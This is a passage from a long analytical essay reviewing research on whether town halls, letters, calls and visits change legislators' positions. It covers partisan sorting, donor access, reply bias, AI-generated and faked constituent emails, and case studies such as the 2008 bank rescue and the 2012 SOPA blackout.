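Town halls are meetings at which constituents question their legislator in public. Unlike most other contact, they require the legislator to be there in person. Clarke and Markovits (2024), in *Congressional Town Halls*, counted over 25,000 of them between 2015 and 2022. Members in danger of losing their seats didn't clearly hold more than others, but members held between two and three more per two-year Congress when the other party controlled the White House. Clarke and Markovits infer that members use town halls largely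 to spread their party's message. Legislators who hold them for that purpose are probably not easy to persuade there.

In early 2017, constituents crowded into Republican town halls to oppose the repeal of the Affordable Care Act. Bussing and colleagues (2022) studied the meetings held between 3 January and 4 May of that year and concluded that "few [Republican] members were persuaded by the constituents who showed up" (quoted in Clarke and Markovits). Some legislators assumed that hostile questioners were part of an organised campaign and discounted views they might otherwise have taken seriously.

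That study compared members who held meetings with members who didn't, so it has the same weakness as the studies of letters. Republicans who feared an angry crowd could cancel, and those who held meetings may have been unusually firm or unusually safe. Even a few changed votes could have mattered, because the House passed the repeal bill on 4 May by 217 votes to 213, and two more members switching to no would have defeated it.

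Experiments on town halls have randomly assigned constituents, not legislators. In 2006, twelve representatives and one senator took part in more than twenty online sessions about immigration and the treatment of detained terrorism suspects, according to the National Civic League's *The New Town Hall*. The researchers recruited a representative sample in each district or state and invited some of them at random. According to Clarke and Markovits's summary, constituents who took part trusted their member more, were more inclined to vote for them, and moved towards the member's position on the issue. Minozzi, Esterling and Neblo (2022) likewise report that people who interacted with their member in an online town hall thought more highly of them.

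Telephone town halls, in which a member speaks to many constituents on one call, had similar effects. In Abernathy, Esterling and colleagues (2019), *Constituent Communication Through Telephone Town Halls*, four members of Congress spoke with constituents on such calls. Participants thought better of both the format and the member afterwards. They liked the format even more when the call kept to a single topic and they had received material to read beforehand.

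These experiments show that a town hall can persuade the audience, but not whether it persuades the legislator, because every legislator in them took part. With only 13 legislators in one study and four in another, even randomly assigning which ones took part would have revealed very little about that effect.

Michael Neblo, an Ohio State University political scientist who has designed such forums for nineteen years, argued for them before a House committee in December 2025. He said that 94% of participants called the online forums very valuable for democracy and would do another. He also said that a national forum held by Representatives Derek Kilmer and William Timmons greatly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties. In a survey for the testimony, about 35% of people who hadn't contacted their representative said one reason was that members wouldn't change their minds. These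 findings are about the public rather than legislators. Neblo even said that members can more easily persuade better-informed constituents to accept unpopular but sensible policies.

These forums could still plausibly influence members. Neblo says that randomly invited people who had been disengaged from politics prepared, turned up and contributed more than those who already call the office. A member would therefore hear from a more representative sample of the district than the mail provides, and would learn people's reasons as well as how many hold each view. Offices seem open to this, since Kielty, Lee and Neblo (2022) found that offices were nearly twice as likely to respond positively to an invitation if the event was meant for learning from constituents instead of justifying the member's position. A researcher could run the missing trial by inviting more offices than there are places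 and drawing lots for who goes first.

Neblo's testimony includes only one claim about legislators' behaviour, which concerns forums in Chile on a proposed new constitution. Participants' distrust of the council drafting it fell by 10 to 15 points, and support for a common pension fund rose by 7%. Neblo says this prompted legislators to pursue policy based on the findings, even though voters rejected the constitution. But Neblo doesn't name the legislators or say what they would have done otherwise, and a pension reform that was already popular might have found sponsors without a forum.

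## Whose messages carry weight, and does the wording matter?

People who write to an office choose to do so, unlike the guests at a randomly invited town hall. In the survey that Neblo presented to the House in December 2025, people with college degrees were more likely than others to say they had contacted Congress in the past year. So were Democrats (25%), compared with Republicans (19%) and independents (18%). In 2008, Republicans wrote more. The Democratic lead may be due to chance, since its standard error is about 3 points if each party supplied a third of the 1,001 respondents, but there is no sign in the survey that Republicans still write more.

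### People prefer to write to their own party

Supporters of both parties would rather write to politicians on their own side. Broockman and Ryan first tested this in the 17 states that then had one senator from each party, so people could contact either. In online surveys, 480 people imagined either that the Senate was considering a change to Social Security they disliked or that an error had cost them a benefit. More than 23% were more willing to contact their own party's senator, and under 7% preferred the other one. Leaving out the senators' party labels cut the preference by about 60%, so party itself seems to explain much of it. The preference was as strong for the missing benefit as for the policy change, although correcting a payment has little to do with ideology.

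People may not do what they tell a survey, so Broockman and Ryan also analysed two email campaigns by a liberal group against a Senate bill on government surveillance. The group randomly assigned each member one of their state's two senators to contact. Of the 117,984 people it asked to sign a petition, about 11.6% signed if the petition went to the Democrat and 10.9% if it went to the Republican (standard error of the difference 0.2 points). It later asked 64,996 people to phone. About 3.4% clicked to get the number if assigned the Democrat and 3.0% if assigned the Republican (standard error 0.1).

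Their third study covered all contact, whether or not a campaign had prompted it. It used 15 House districts where the 2006 election was decided by one percentage point or less, so luck largely determined whose party won. People whose party had narrowly won were 7.9 percentage points more likely (standard error 3.3) to say that someone in their household had contacted the representative, from a base of about 31%. The sample is small, and the answers depend on memory. But a House district has only one representative, so some people probably stayed silent, whereas a voter in a split state can write to the other senator. Of those who had contacted the narrow winners, 50% shared the member's party and 40% belonged to the other party.

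A campaign loses fairly few callers by targeting the other party. The liberal group lost about one would-be caller in eight by sending people to the Republican, so a call to the Republican had to be worth only about 15% more than a call to the Democrat to make up for the loss. Whether it was worth more depends on how legislators treat people who disagree with them.

### Legislators doubt the people who disagree with them

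Butler and Dynes (2015), in *How Politicians Discount the Opinions of Constituents with Whom They Disagree*, showed state legislators and municipal officials a letter supposedly from a constituent. Half read a letter that agreed with their own position on an issue, and half read one that opposed it. Those who read an opposing letter were less likely to believe that the writer understood the issue or felt strongly about it, and more likely to think it was a form letter from an interest group. According to Butler and Dynes, the finding applies to nonpartisan issues as well as partisan ones.

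Some of this could be reasonable, since an official who has studied an issue might expect other well-informed people to share their view. But that doesn't explain why officials would think that writers who disagree with them care less. If legislators respond to contact because it shows how strongly people feel, opponents' letters lose much of their influence even before legislators consider the arguments.

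In another survey experiment, Butler and Dynes found that asking ordinary adults to explain their position on an issue made them much more likely to discount opposing opinions. Legislators explain their positions constantly, so a campaign has good reason to reach them before they have taken one in public. But both experiments measured what people thought of an opinion, not how officials voted.

Sorting and discounting also reinforce each other. Suppose a district splits evenly on a bill along party lines, and the member hears from five people in their own party for every four in the other, as in the closely fought districts. About 56% of the letters support the member's position. If the member also gives opposing letters only three-quarters of the weight of supporting ones, support in the district appears to be about 63%.

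### Donors meet more senior people

An office may also treat constituents differently if it knows they give money. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal organisation with about 3.5 million members, sought meetings with 191 US representatives of one party who had not cosponsored a bill to ban a chemical. In each district it had found about a dozen members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to attend. Its emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called them "local campaign donors", while its emails to the other 127 called them "local constituents". The table shows the most senior person each office offered for a meeting.

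| Most senior person at the meeting | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Legislative assistant or district director | 25.2% | 18.8% |
| Other staff in the district | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| No meeting | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Mentioning donations made little difference to whether the group got a meeting, but it affected who attended. Eight of the 64 donor groups met the member or the chief of staff, compared with three of the 127 constituent groups. With only 11 such meetings, the five-to-one ratio is imprecise, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If only meetings with the member are counted, the difference would arise by chance 7% of the time.

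The emails never said that anyone had donated to the member being contacted. Schedulers may have hoped for a donation, or assumed that donors know more about policy or care more about the bill. All the attendees were constituents, so the experiment also can't measure the effect of living in the district.

The study also does not show that the better meetings changed anyone's position. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in the same proportion in both groups, and the bill never came to a vote. The left-hand column shows that only 5.5% of ordinary constituent groups met anyone at the level of legislative director or above, so such groups should expect to have to persuade a legislative assistant or someone in the district office.

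### Who gets a reply

Much of the research on unequal treatment measures how often officials reply to constituents. In an audit experiment, researchers send officials nearly identical messages from invented constituents, vary one trait, such as a name that suggests the sender's race, and compare reply rates. *How responsive are political elites*, a meta-analysis of more than 50 such experiments since 2011, reports that racial and ethnic minorities are significantly less likely to get a response. Its review of the literature suggests that officials' personal biases explain some of the inequality better than electoral calculation does.

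A later audit, *Responsiveness to coethnics and cominorities*, found that state legislators replied more often to white and Black constituents than to Latino constituents. Black legislators did not favour Black constituents. Latino legislators seemed to favour Latino and Black constituents, but there were too few Latino legislators to be sure.

The evidence on class is less consistent. Three field experiments found that state legislators replied less often to people with less education. Four others, one with American mayors, varied the writer's occupation or life story and found no bias against poorer writers. In Germany, Britain and the Netherlands, legislators were slightly more responsive to writers of their own party and to those of higher social class, and ethnicity made no difference. Each of these studies represented class differently, and an aide may infer more from spelling mistakes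 than from a job title.

A reply is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, because an office can answer a letter warmly while opposing everything in it. Unequal replies may matter more over time, because people who get no answer have less reason to write again. In Neblo's survey, more than 40% of those who had not contacted their representative believed that members don't care about their concerns. If Miler is right that members think most readily of the groups they hear from often, they will tend to overlook people who stop writing.

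Officials may also judge a channel by who uses it. Schiff (2026), in *Disagreement driven disengagement?*, surveyed local policymakers and the public and found some evidence that policymakers are more willing to respond through a channel if they think their own supporters use it. If so, the same complaint could be more likely to get a response by letter than on social media, or the reverse, depending on which channel the official thinks supporters use.

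### Do sources or stories help?

Constituents have more control over what they write than over their party or race. Bergan (2023), in *Contacting your legislator?*, advises people who write to state legislators to cite their sources. This advice fits Butler and Dynes's experiments. If a legislator assumes that constituents who disagree don't understand the issue, a reference to a state audit or published study gives the office something to check, which may correct the assumption.

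The trials on votes don't test this advice, since neither the New Hampshire emails nor the Michigan calls compared messages with and without sources. The closest evidence, from Zelizer's briefings on veterans' bills, suggests that legislators do use facts, but these came from the caucus's own intern, whom members had more reason to trust than a stranger emailing them.

Campaigners often advise people to tell a personal story, and congressional staff say they value personalised messages. No experiment seems to have randomly varied whether constituents told a story or gave an argument and then recorded the legislator's position. The Michigan trial is weak evidence that content matters less than campaigners think. Voters there only had to give their names and ask for a yes vote, and the estimated effect was still 12 points. A story might have increased the effect if the aide who logged the call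 had passed it on.

A story can at least show that a real person wrote the letter, which matters more now that software can write one in seconds.

### Letters that a machine wrote

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether legislative offices treat machine-written letters differently (Brookings, *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*). Students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues. The researchers trained GPT-3, at the time OpenAI's most advanced language model, on those letters and had it write more. They sent the students' letters and the model's to more than 7,100 state legislators (Gothamist, *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*).

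The machine's letters got fewer replies, but the gap was just 2% overall, presumably meaning percentage points. The results by issue were:

| Issue | Replies to machine-written letters compared with human ones |
|---|---|
| Gun control | virtually the same |
| Health care | virtually the same |
| Education | more |
| Reproductive rights, policing and taxes, taken together | fewer |

The last row follows from the others because something must account for the overall gap. The trial is far larger than any of those on votes. Even if each legislator had received only one letter, the standard error of the gap would be at most about 1.2 points.

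The equal reply rates show that a machine's letter could pass through a legislator's office about as well as a student's, but they don't prove that the offices were fooled. An aide who answers everything on gun control with the same template would produce the same result without reading closely. Some legislators said afterwards that they spot fakes by the lack of local detail, or because their districts are so small that they recognise the names. GPT-3 was a weak writer by today's standards, and anyone can now ask a chatbot to include local details, such as a closed bridge.

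### Fake constituents in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent case involves a regulator, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which oversees air pollution in the Los Angeles area. In June 2025 it was considering limits on pollution from gas appliances and received more than 20,000 comments against them through CiviClick, a Washington company that sells what it calls an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed writers, at least three said they had written nothing, according to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026). An opinion article published by ArcaMax says that most of those who replied denied writing the comments. The two accounts are compatible, but the sample was too small to show what share of the comments were fake.

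According to Planning Magazine, the emails swayed the board. That is possible, since two members changing sides would have reversed the result. But opponents, including the utility SoCalGas, were also campaigning against the rules, which they called a ban on gas appliances, so the board might have voted the same way without the emails.

Similar complaints have come from elsewhere in California. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that a group organised by the Bay Area Council used another platform, Speak4, to email the board of the Bay Area's air district. It says the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten messages went out without the named person's consent. The Sierra Club supported the rules in southern California, so it has an interest in discrediting the emails against them. Government Technology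 reports the Sierra Club's claim that a campaign in North Carolina used CiviClick to support a gas pipeline expansion.

In spring 2026, New York state lawmakers each received between 300 and 5,000 emails supporting the governor's plan to cut car insurance premiums, according to Streetsblog's *Talk About Insurance Fraud! Big Tech Floods Pols' In-Boxes With Fake Emails*. The emails came from Citizens For Affordable Rates, a group that had spent more than $8 million of Uber's money on the issue. One bore the name of a man who had died in 2015. The group blamed "technical anomalies", and a Newsday report suggested an out-of-date database. Nobody has shown that AI wrote the emails, and fakery on this scale is possible without it. A 2021 report by New York's attorney general, cited by Streetsblog, found that the federal telecoms regulator had received more than 8.5 million fake comments during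 the fight over net neutrality.

A staff member in one New York office caught the fake emails by looking up a few senders in the voter rolls, where none of them appeared. Another office didn't discover the problem until a reporter asked. In under half an hour, it found a response to its standard reply from a man asking how his name had got onto an email he never sent. Brooklyn's Kalman Yeger had noticed nothing unusual and called the emails "no different from all the other robotrash we get".

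Better tools for checking senders seem slow to arrive. In Britain, the MP Nick Smith told the House of Commons that unwanted email was a known problem with no easy solution and that Microsoft's Copilot was unlikely to provide one, according to Hansard's *Technology*. In Washington, staff have begun using chatbots to sort constituent mail, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Software may therefore both write and sort some letters, with an aide seeing only the count.

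### Do offices now discount written messages?

Staff already valued form messages very little before chatbots arrived. The Congressional Management Foundation's *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* describes a clear trend of identical emails losing their effect and recommends building relationships instead. It appears to rely on the same staff survey that LegBranch describes, so the two are probably not separate evidence. Neblo likewise testified that email, petitions and other low-effort digital channels can make messages seem less authentic to staff.

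No one seems to have measured whether offices have become more sceptical of individually worded letters since 2022, but there is a good theoretical reason to expect it. Chatbots make letters easier to write, so a letter is weaker evidence that its writer cares a great deal. Suppose a bill has 1,000 supporters, 100 of whom care about it a great deal. If a letter takes half an hour to write, perhaps 20 of those 100 will write, along with 9 of the other 900. More than two-thirds of the office's 29 letters then come from people who care a great deal. If a chatbot cuts the work to a minute, perhaps 50 of the 100 and 270 of the 900 will write. The office then gets 320 letters, eleven times as many, although nobody's opinion has changed, and only 16% come from people who care a great deal.

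Staff could recognize form letters, and Henderson and colleagues found that they gave less weight to letters with similar wording. A campaign can now avoid that penalty by using software to word each message differently. Once offices know this, they have reason to doubt every well-written letter, including those that constituents spent hours writing themselves. Butler and Dynes's results suggest that the doubt will fall mainly on letters the legislator disagrees with, since officials were already inclined to attribute those to interest groups.

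This also makes the New Hampshire trial a weaker guide to how legislators respond today. Three emails may have changed votes there because legislators rarely got any. A New York assembly member who has 5,000 emails about car insurance has less reason to notice three more.

Checking identities would solve only part of the problem. An office that matched every sender to the electoral roll and asked each to confirm their message would know that real constituents held those views, which is useful if the legislator wants to know which side people are on. The office would learn little about how much they cared, because confirming takes only one more click. A constituent who asks a chatbot to put a real grievance into good English is also still a constituent, and the chatbot may make the office's response fairer to people whose spelling would otherwise count against them.

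### What still takes effort

Contact is harder to fake when the office can see that it took someone's time. A dozen people who visit a district office on a weekday have each given up a morning. Someone who asks a question at a town hall has to be there in person and can answer a follow-up. Live phone calls fall in between, because a caller has to talk to an aide, but software can now hold a conversation too. A local group that has dealt with an office for years would risk its reputation by sending fakes, so the office has reason to trust its members' letters even though it can no longer tell from a letter alone whether it is real. This doesn't show that visits change more votes than emails. In Camp and colleagues' experiment, the citizen advocate's 22 meetings took plenty of effort and had no detectable effect.

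Effort is also an unfair measure of how much people care. In Neblo's survey, more than 47% of those who had not contacted their representative said it was too difficult or took too long. A retired lawyer can visit the district office over a minor irritation, while a nurse working double shifts has no time to go about something that affects her every day. The more offices rely on visits to judge who is serious, the more they will hear from people with time to spare.

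## Does it matter how prominent or partisan the issue is?

A legislator's office learns more from a letter or visit when it isn't already hearing about the issue from many other sources. How much it hears depends largely on the issue's salience, the attention the public and the media give it.

There is a good case that contact works best on quiet issues. A few messages may be all that a legislator hears from home about an obscure bill, and party leaders often leave members free to vote as they like. The Michigan anti-bullying bill was fairly quiet, and a few dozen calls seem to have moved votes on it. Contact could also matter more on prominent bills, because voters are watching and a legislator who ignores them runs a greater risk at the next election. But by the time a bill is prominent, most legislators have taken a public position, the parties have chosen sides, and the mail comes from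 both camps.

Prominence and partisanship don't always go together. The parties split on many bills that most people have never heard of, and an issue can dominate the news while members of each party disagree among themselves.

### What legislators do when voters aren't watching

Disasters crowd politics out of the news, and their timing doesn't depend on what Congress is voting on. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, used disasters to compare how US House members vote when the public is paying attention and when it isn't. The study covered 666 roll calls on the final passage of bills between 2005 and 2018.

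No poll shows what every district wanted on every bill, so the researchers used the district's campaign donors as a guide. For example, someone who works in wind power and gives to a candidate counts as favouring a bill that the renewable energy industry supports. The researchers kept only the cases in which more than 62.5% of the donors with a stake in the bill were on the same side. Members voted with that side 74% of the time.

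The researchers then added up each member's donations over the previous election cycle from interest groups on the opposite side. In 81% of cases there were none. Each additional $11,000 or so was associated with an 8.3-percentage-point fall in the chance of voting with the district. This alone is weak evidence of influence, because groups may give to members who already agree with them. But news events don't change past donations. On 63 votes held while a disaster, terrorist attack or mass shooting dominated the news, the same amount was associated with a fall of 20.8 points, 12.5 points more (standard error about 3.6). One of these votes, on repealing a tax on medical devices, took place the day after a gunman killed nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015.

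Distraction had a detectable effect only on members with a financial incentive to go against their district. This extra effect weakened when the sample included districts whose donors were evenly split, where a member can side with an interest group without upsetting a clear majority.

There are reasons for caution about the main result, which rests on 63 votes. On another 95 votes, when the news was only moderately crowded, Balles and colleagues found no extra effect, although one might expect a smaller one. Part of the main result may also come from party leaders, who seem to have brought some controversial bills forward after disasters when the other party held the White House or the Senate. The researchers' measure also relies on donors, who are wealthier than other constituents, though it did track California ballot results and national surveys.

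Nobody in this study wrote to a legislator, but the study suggests that quiet issues can both help and hurt constituents. Vin Weber, a former Republican congressman, said in 1995 that if a supportive group cares a great deal about an issue and nobody in the district knows about it, "the special interest will get its way". A handful of calls would show a member that somebody in the district does know, which may be why a few messages can matter on an obscure bill. If so, a local group would have most to gain from contacting legislators when it faces a well-funded opponent and the press isn't interested.

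### Do legislators follow voters more closely on prominent laws?

Matsusaka compared state legislators' votes with referendum results and recorded how the state's leading newspaper had covered each law. Compared with laws the paper had ignored, legislators voted with their district's majority 16.9 percentage points more often on laws that had made the front page and 10.7 points more often on laws covered on the inside pages.

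Those gaps shrank when he compared each legislator's votes with the same legislator's votes on other laws. The front-page gap fell to 4.6 points and the inside-page gap to −1.4 points, both with a standard error of 3.7. Press attention might therefore have no effect, or an effect as large as 12 points.

Ideology mattered far more. Legislators voted with their district 92.9% of the time when its view matched their own ideology, but seldom when it didn't. Matsusaka argues that elections work mainly by selection, meaning that voters choose legislators who share most of their views, and those legislators then vote as they believe. If legislators instead followed voters for fear of losing their seats, those in their last permitted term should vote with their districts less often than others do. The difference was only 1 to 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

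In 2000, for example, Alaska's legislature legalised a form of wolf hunting that voters had banned less than four years earlier, so every member had recent evidence of what their district thought. About half of them still voted against their district's majority, and voters then repealed the law. Those members would have learned little about their districts' views from receiving many letters.

District opinion had some influence on votes. Matsusaka estimates that a legislator ideologically opposed to a law had a 20% chance of voting for it if 40% of the district supported it, and a 50% chance if 60% did. He left laws with no partisan slant out of his comparison of ideology and district opinion. On those laws, legislators' convictions guide them least and contact has the most room to change their positions.

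Congress has sometimes shown clearer signs of re-election pressure. In July 2008 it passed a housing bill that let the government insure up to $300 billion of refinanced mortgages. *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2009) found that Republicans were more likely to vote for the bill if mortgage defaults had risen in their districts. A one-standard-deviation increase in the default rate raised the chance of a yes vote by 12.6 percentage points. Defaults on car loans and credit cards, which the bill did not address, made no difference. Members responded mainly to defaults among their own party's voters, and more strongly in closely contested seats. They were responding to their constituents' circumstances, whether or not anyone had written to them.

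Matsusaka also found some evidence of party pressure. Legislators who disagreed with their district were much less likely to vote with it when the roll call was close. This would fit with party leaders pressing members only when they need the votes, although the pattern weakened in some of his tests. Campaigners therefore face the most pressure from party leaders on close votes, where persuading a few legislators could change the result. Parliamentary parties can often push their members even harder.

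### Why groups take popular causes to the public

Kollman's distinction between an issue's popularity and its salience helps explain which campaigns produce contact. For his dissertation, Kollman interviewed the leaders of more than 60 interest groups and compared the groups' positions with opinion polls. Groups that broadly agreed with the public appealed to the public more.

If groups mostly go to the public when the public is already on their side, legislators who vote with the callers may simply be voting with general opinion. This selection problem adds to the one created by campaigners choosing which legislators to approach. Legislators can also take even a small campaign as a sign that its organisers would welcome a wider public debate, since a group with an unpopular cause would rather keep it quiet.

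A campaign can reveal how salient an issue is, but it can also make the issue more salient. According to McKissick, Kollman's formal model treats salience as fixed, which Kollman acknowledges is unrealistic. In each of the three surges of contact that follow, people called because the issue was in the news, and the calls then became news.

### The bank rescue of 2008

In September 2008 the Bush administration asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage debt from banks. By 25 September, California senator Dianne Feinstein's offices had received 39,180 emails, calls and letters, the overwhelming majority against the plan (Los Angeles Times' *Masses aren’t buying bailout*). The House couldn't count its calls, according to Roll Call's *Bailout Vote Slows House Computer Systems* (2008), but an official said the messages sent through its website numbered "in the millions" (CBS News' *House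 Deals With Unprecedented Website Troubles*).

Callers were much more opposed to the plan than poll respondents were. Rasmussen found 44% against it and 25% in favour, while Gallup found that more than 75% wanted Congress to pass a rescue. Feinstein eventually received 91,000 calls, 85,000 of them against the plan (CBS News' *91,000 Bailout Calls -- 85,000 Against -- To Feinstein*). Even by Rasmussen's figures, opponents were about eight times as likely to call as supporters. Feinstein voted for the plan anyway, four years before her next election.

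On 29 September 2008 the House rejected the financial bailout bill, with leaders twelve votes short. Binder and Spindel (2008), in *The Financial Bailout Bill Heads Back to the House*, found that members in the fifty or so contested seats voted overwhelmingly against it, while nearly all of the two dozen or so retiring members voted for it. This is the best evidence that fear of voters mattered, since retiring members presumably got angry calls too. But retiring members also tend to be older and closer to the leadership, and some of the opposition came from conviction. Nearly three-quarters of conservative Republicans opposed the bill, as did many of the most liberal Democrats.

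The House passed an amended version that Friday by 263 votes to 171. According to The Washington Times (2008), 58 members switched to yes, 25 of them Republicans and 33 Democrats, and one switched to no. Many things had changed in four days:

- The Dow Jones index had fallen by more than 700 points after Monday's vote.
- The Senate had added about $150 billion of tax breaks and a higher limit on insured bank deposits.
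- Barack Obama, then the Democratic candidate for president, had lobbied members of the Congressional Black Caucus, who made up a third of the Democrats who switched.
- The calls had changed too. Calls to Howard Coble, a North Carolina Republican, had been nine to one against the bill, and then the balance flipped.

Good Authority's *Is that a $700 billion bazooka in your pocket?* (2008) calls it plausible that members who switched their votes on the bailout were responding to the market crash, but it had no district-level data to test this. The crash frightened constituents into calling and also gave members their own reason to reconsider, so members could have switched after the calls even if the calls had no effect. Businesses were also calling by then, according to ABC7 News' *How Bay Area lawmakers voted on the bailout*.

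The one member who switched to no, Jim McDermott of Washington, said his office phones had "melted" the morning after the Senate vote (Congressional Record), but he blamed his switch on Senate Republicans' changes to the bill. Politicians' own accounts can understate the effect of calls or overstate it, since legislators have good reason to tell people that their calls worked. In a letter reproduced by the blog Calculated Risk (2008), California's other senator, Barbara Boxer, told constituents that their calls had stopped the original plan, while defending the amended one.

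Public anger probably helped to defeat the bill on Monday, since the members with the most to fear from voters were the most opposed. The calls may have added to that fear, or only confirmed what members could read in the newspapers. Either way, no single group's calls can have mattered much. Fifty calls would have been a heavy campaign in Michigan, but only one in 1,800 of the calls Feinstein received.

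### The online piracy bills of 2012

Two bills, the House's Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the Senate's PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), would have given prosecutors and copyright holders new powers against websites that distributed pirated films and music. Hollywood, the recording industry and the US Chamber of Commerce backed the bills, which had sponsors in both parties. On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia, Reddit and thousands of other sites shut down for the day in protest.

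Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013), in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, say that several million people phoned or emailed Congress on the day of the SOPA and PIPA blackout. The available counts are less complete. EFF, a digital rights group that opposed the bills, helped people send more than a million emails, and two campaign sites sent another 350,000 (CBS News, *SOPA and PIPA Internet blackout aftermath, staggering numbers*). Eight million people looked up their representatives through Wikipedia, but it is unclear how many of them called (Techdirt, *8 Million People Looked Up Their Elected Officials' Contact Info*, 2012).

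ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, was keeping a list of every member's position on the two bills:

| Position | Start of 18 January | Early on 19 January |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning no | no such category | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

This is the largest and fastest shift in any of the three cases, but few members reversed their position. ProPublica found nobody who came out in favour that day, so at most about 15 of the 111 new opponents and doubters had been listed as supporters before. The rest had no known position, and some of them may have opposed the bills all along without anyone having asked, particularly as ProPublica relied on readers to send in updates.

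At least six cosponsors withdrew that day. Another, Senator Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, announced late that night that she was withdrawing her support, and thanked the people who had contacted her because "your concerns deserve consideration" (Roll Call's *Internet Piracy Bills Lose Support* (2012)). Others kept open the option of supporting the bill later. Ben Cardin of Maryland, for example, said he wouldn't vote for PIPA as written but remained a cosponsor.

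Slow-moving pressures can't explain a shift on this scale in a single day, so the blackout almost certainly caused most of it. It is harder to tell how much of the blackout's effect came from constituents' messages, because the blackout was also a news story and a show of strength by some of the world's most popular websites. The White House had also come out against the bills the week before. According to idobi's *What did SOPA Blackout accomplish?*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had said the day before the blackout that it would count the bills in its ratings of members, and the founder of the blog RedState had threatened the bills' supporters with primary challengers.

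The pattern of defections suggests that these conservative pressures mattered. By idobi's count, PIPA lost a quarter of its 16 Republican cosponsors that day. Of its 23 Democratic cosponsors, only Cardin is known to have turned against the bill as written, and he remained a cosponsor. The senators who quickly joined the opposition included 14 Republicans and two Democrats, according to International Business Times. Wikipedia's users included voters of both parties, so messages from constituents alone should have moved the two sides more evenly. Democrats may also have been more reluctant to cross Hollywood.

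Senate leaders postponed PIPA indefinitely on 20 January, before its opponents had shown that they had the votes to block it. ProPublica's *The PIPA Bill* lists 31 senators in favour, 22 against, 15 leaning no and 32 unknown. The 37 against or leaning no were four short of the 41 needed to block a bill under Senate rules. Neither bill ever had a roll-call vote, so nobody can say how the members would have voted.

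Benkler and colleagues doubt that other campaigns could repeat this. The subject fascinated people who knew how to organise online, and the campaign only had to stop a bill, in a system where bills can be stopped at many points.

### When the parties are already at war

Contact also surges on partisan issues, but then it comes from both sides. During the 2011 standoff over raising the limit on federal borrowing, President Obama asked the public to speak up, the liberal group MoveOn held protests at members' district offices, and the conservative group FreedomWorks gave out phone numbers and talking points against the House Republican leader's plan (Los Angeles Times' *Congress overwhelmed with public input on debt debate* (2011)). One Republican's office reported a wide range of opinions. Senator Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, received more than 5,500 emails and hundreds of calls, many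 of them backing Obama's position. Nelson concluded that most people just wanted Congress to act, and said he agreed.

The 2017 attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act is the hardest of the three surges to assess, partly because there seems to be no national count of the calls and letters. Republicans had promised repeal for seven years. The House narrowly passed its bill in May despite the hostile town halls, which seem to have persuaded few Republicans. In July a more limited bill failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51 when three Republicans, Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and John McCain, voted no with every Democrat.

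McCain and Murkowski had both voted for repeal in 2015, when Obama was certain to veto it. By the time they changed position, contact had surged, but their votes could also now take away people's insurance. Hospitals, doctors' groups and some Republican governors opposed the bills too, while President Trump and the party leadership pressed for a yes vote. Most Republicans got a similar volume of calls and still supported repeal. Contact therefore seems to have had little effect on the typical member, though it might have changed one or two votes, which was enough to decide the result in that Senate.

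### Which stage of a bill contact can move

Legislators are easier to influence before they commit to a position. *Consistency versus Responsiveness*, a study of when US House members change sides, starts from earlier findings that they rarely do. In the 2012 figures, too, most of the movement came from members who hadn't declared a view. Organised groups also seem to have more influence early on. According to PoliSciData's summary of research on Congress, endorsements from well-connected groups help a bill attract its first cosponsors but have less direct influence later.

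The table is a judgement about where contact has the best chance, since no trial has compared the stages.

| Type of issue | Getting on or off the agenda | Cosponsorship | Amendment | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, with no party line | good chance | good chance | some chance, if the sender knows the subject | some chance, if there is a vote |
| Prominent, with both parties divided | good chance, mainly of stopping a bill | good chance | good chance | some chance with undeclared members |
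| Prominent, with the parties opposed | little chance | little chance | some chance | little chance with most members, but a few can decide a close vote |

The trials in Michigan and New Hampshire measured votes on low-profile issues, and they suggest that contact can affect the final vote. But most obscure bills never reach a final vote, so a call that gets an office to look at a bill may matter more than a call just before the roll call.

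The evidence is thinnest for amendments, though they may be the most realistic target on a prominent bill. In 2008 Donna Edwards, a Maryland Democrat, wanted the rescue to prevent foreclosures and switched to yes after receiving assurances. In 2012 the 41 members leaning no mostly objected to the bills as written. Changes to a bill are easier for callers to ask for because a member can promise them without admitting to having been wrong.

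Contact may work best just as an issue becomes prominent, as AI is now doing, because legislators need a position and many don't have one yet. During the 2012 campaign, 429 members of Congress were still undeclared on the morning of the blackout. On health care, by contrast, nearly every member had taken a side years before 2017.

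## Does contact work better on local and state officials than on national ones?

Contact has the most room to change a position on issues that get little public attention and have no party line. Such issues should be more common in city councils and state legislatures than in Congress, so the same letter might have more effect there. Nobody appears to have tested this by randomly assigning the same messages to officials at different levels. The trials that measured votes took place in state legislatures, and most of the evidence on local government comes from meeting records, so any comparison of levels relies on studies that also differ in subject and method.

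### What differs between the levels

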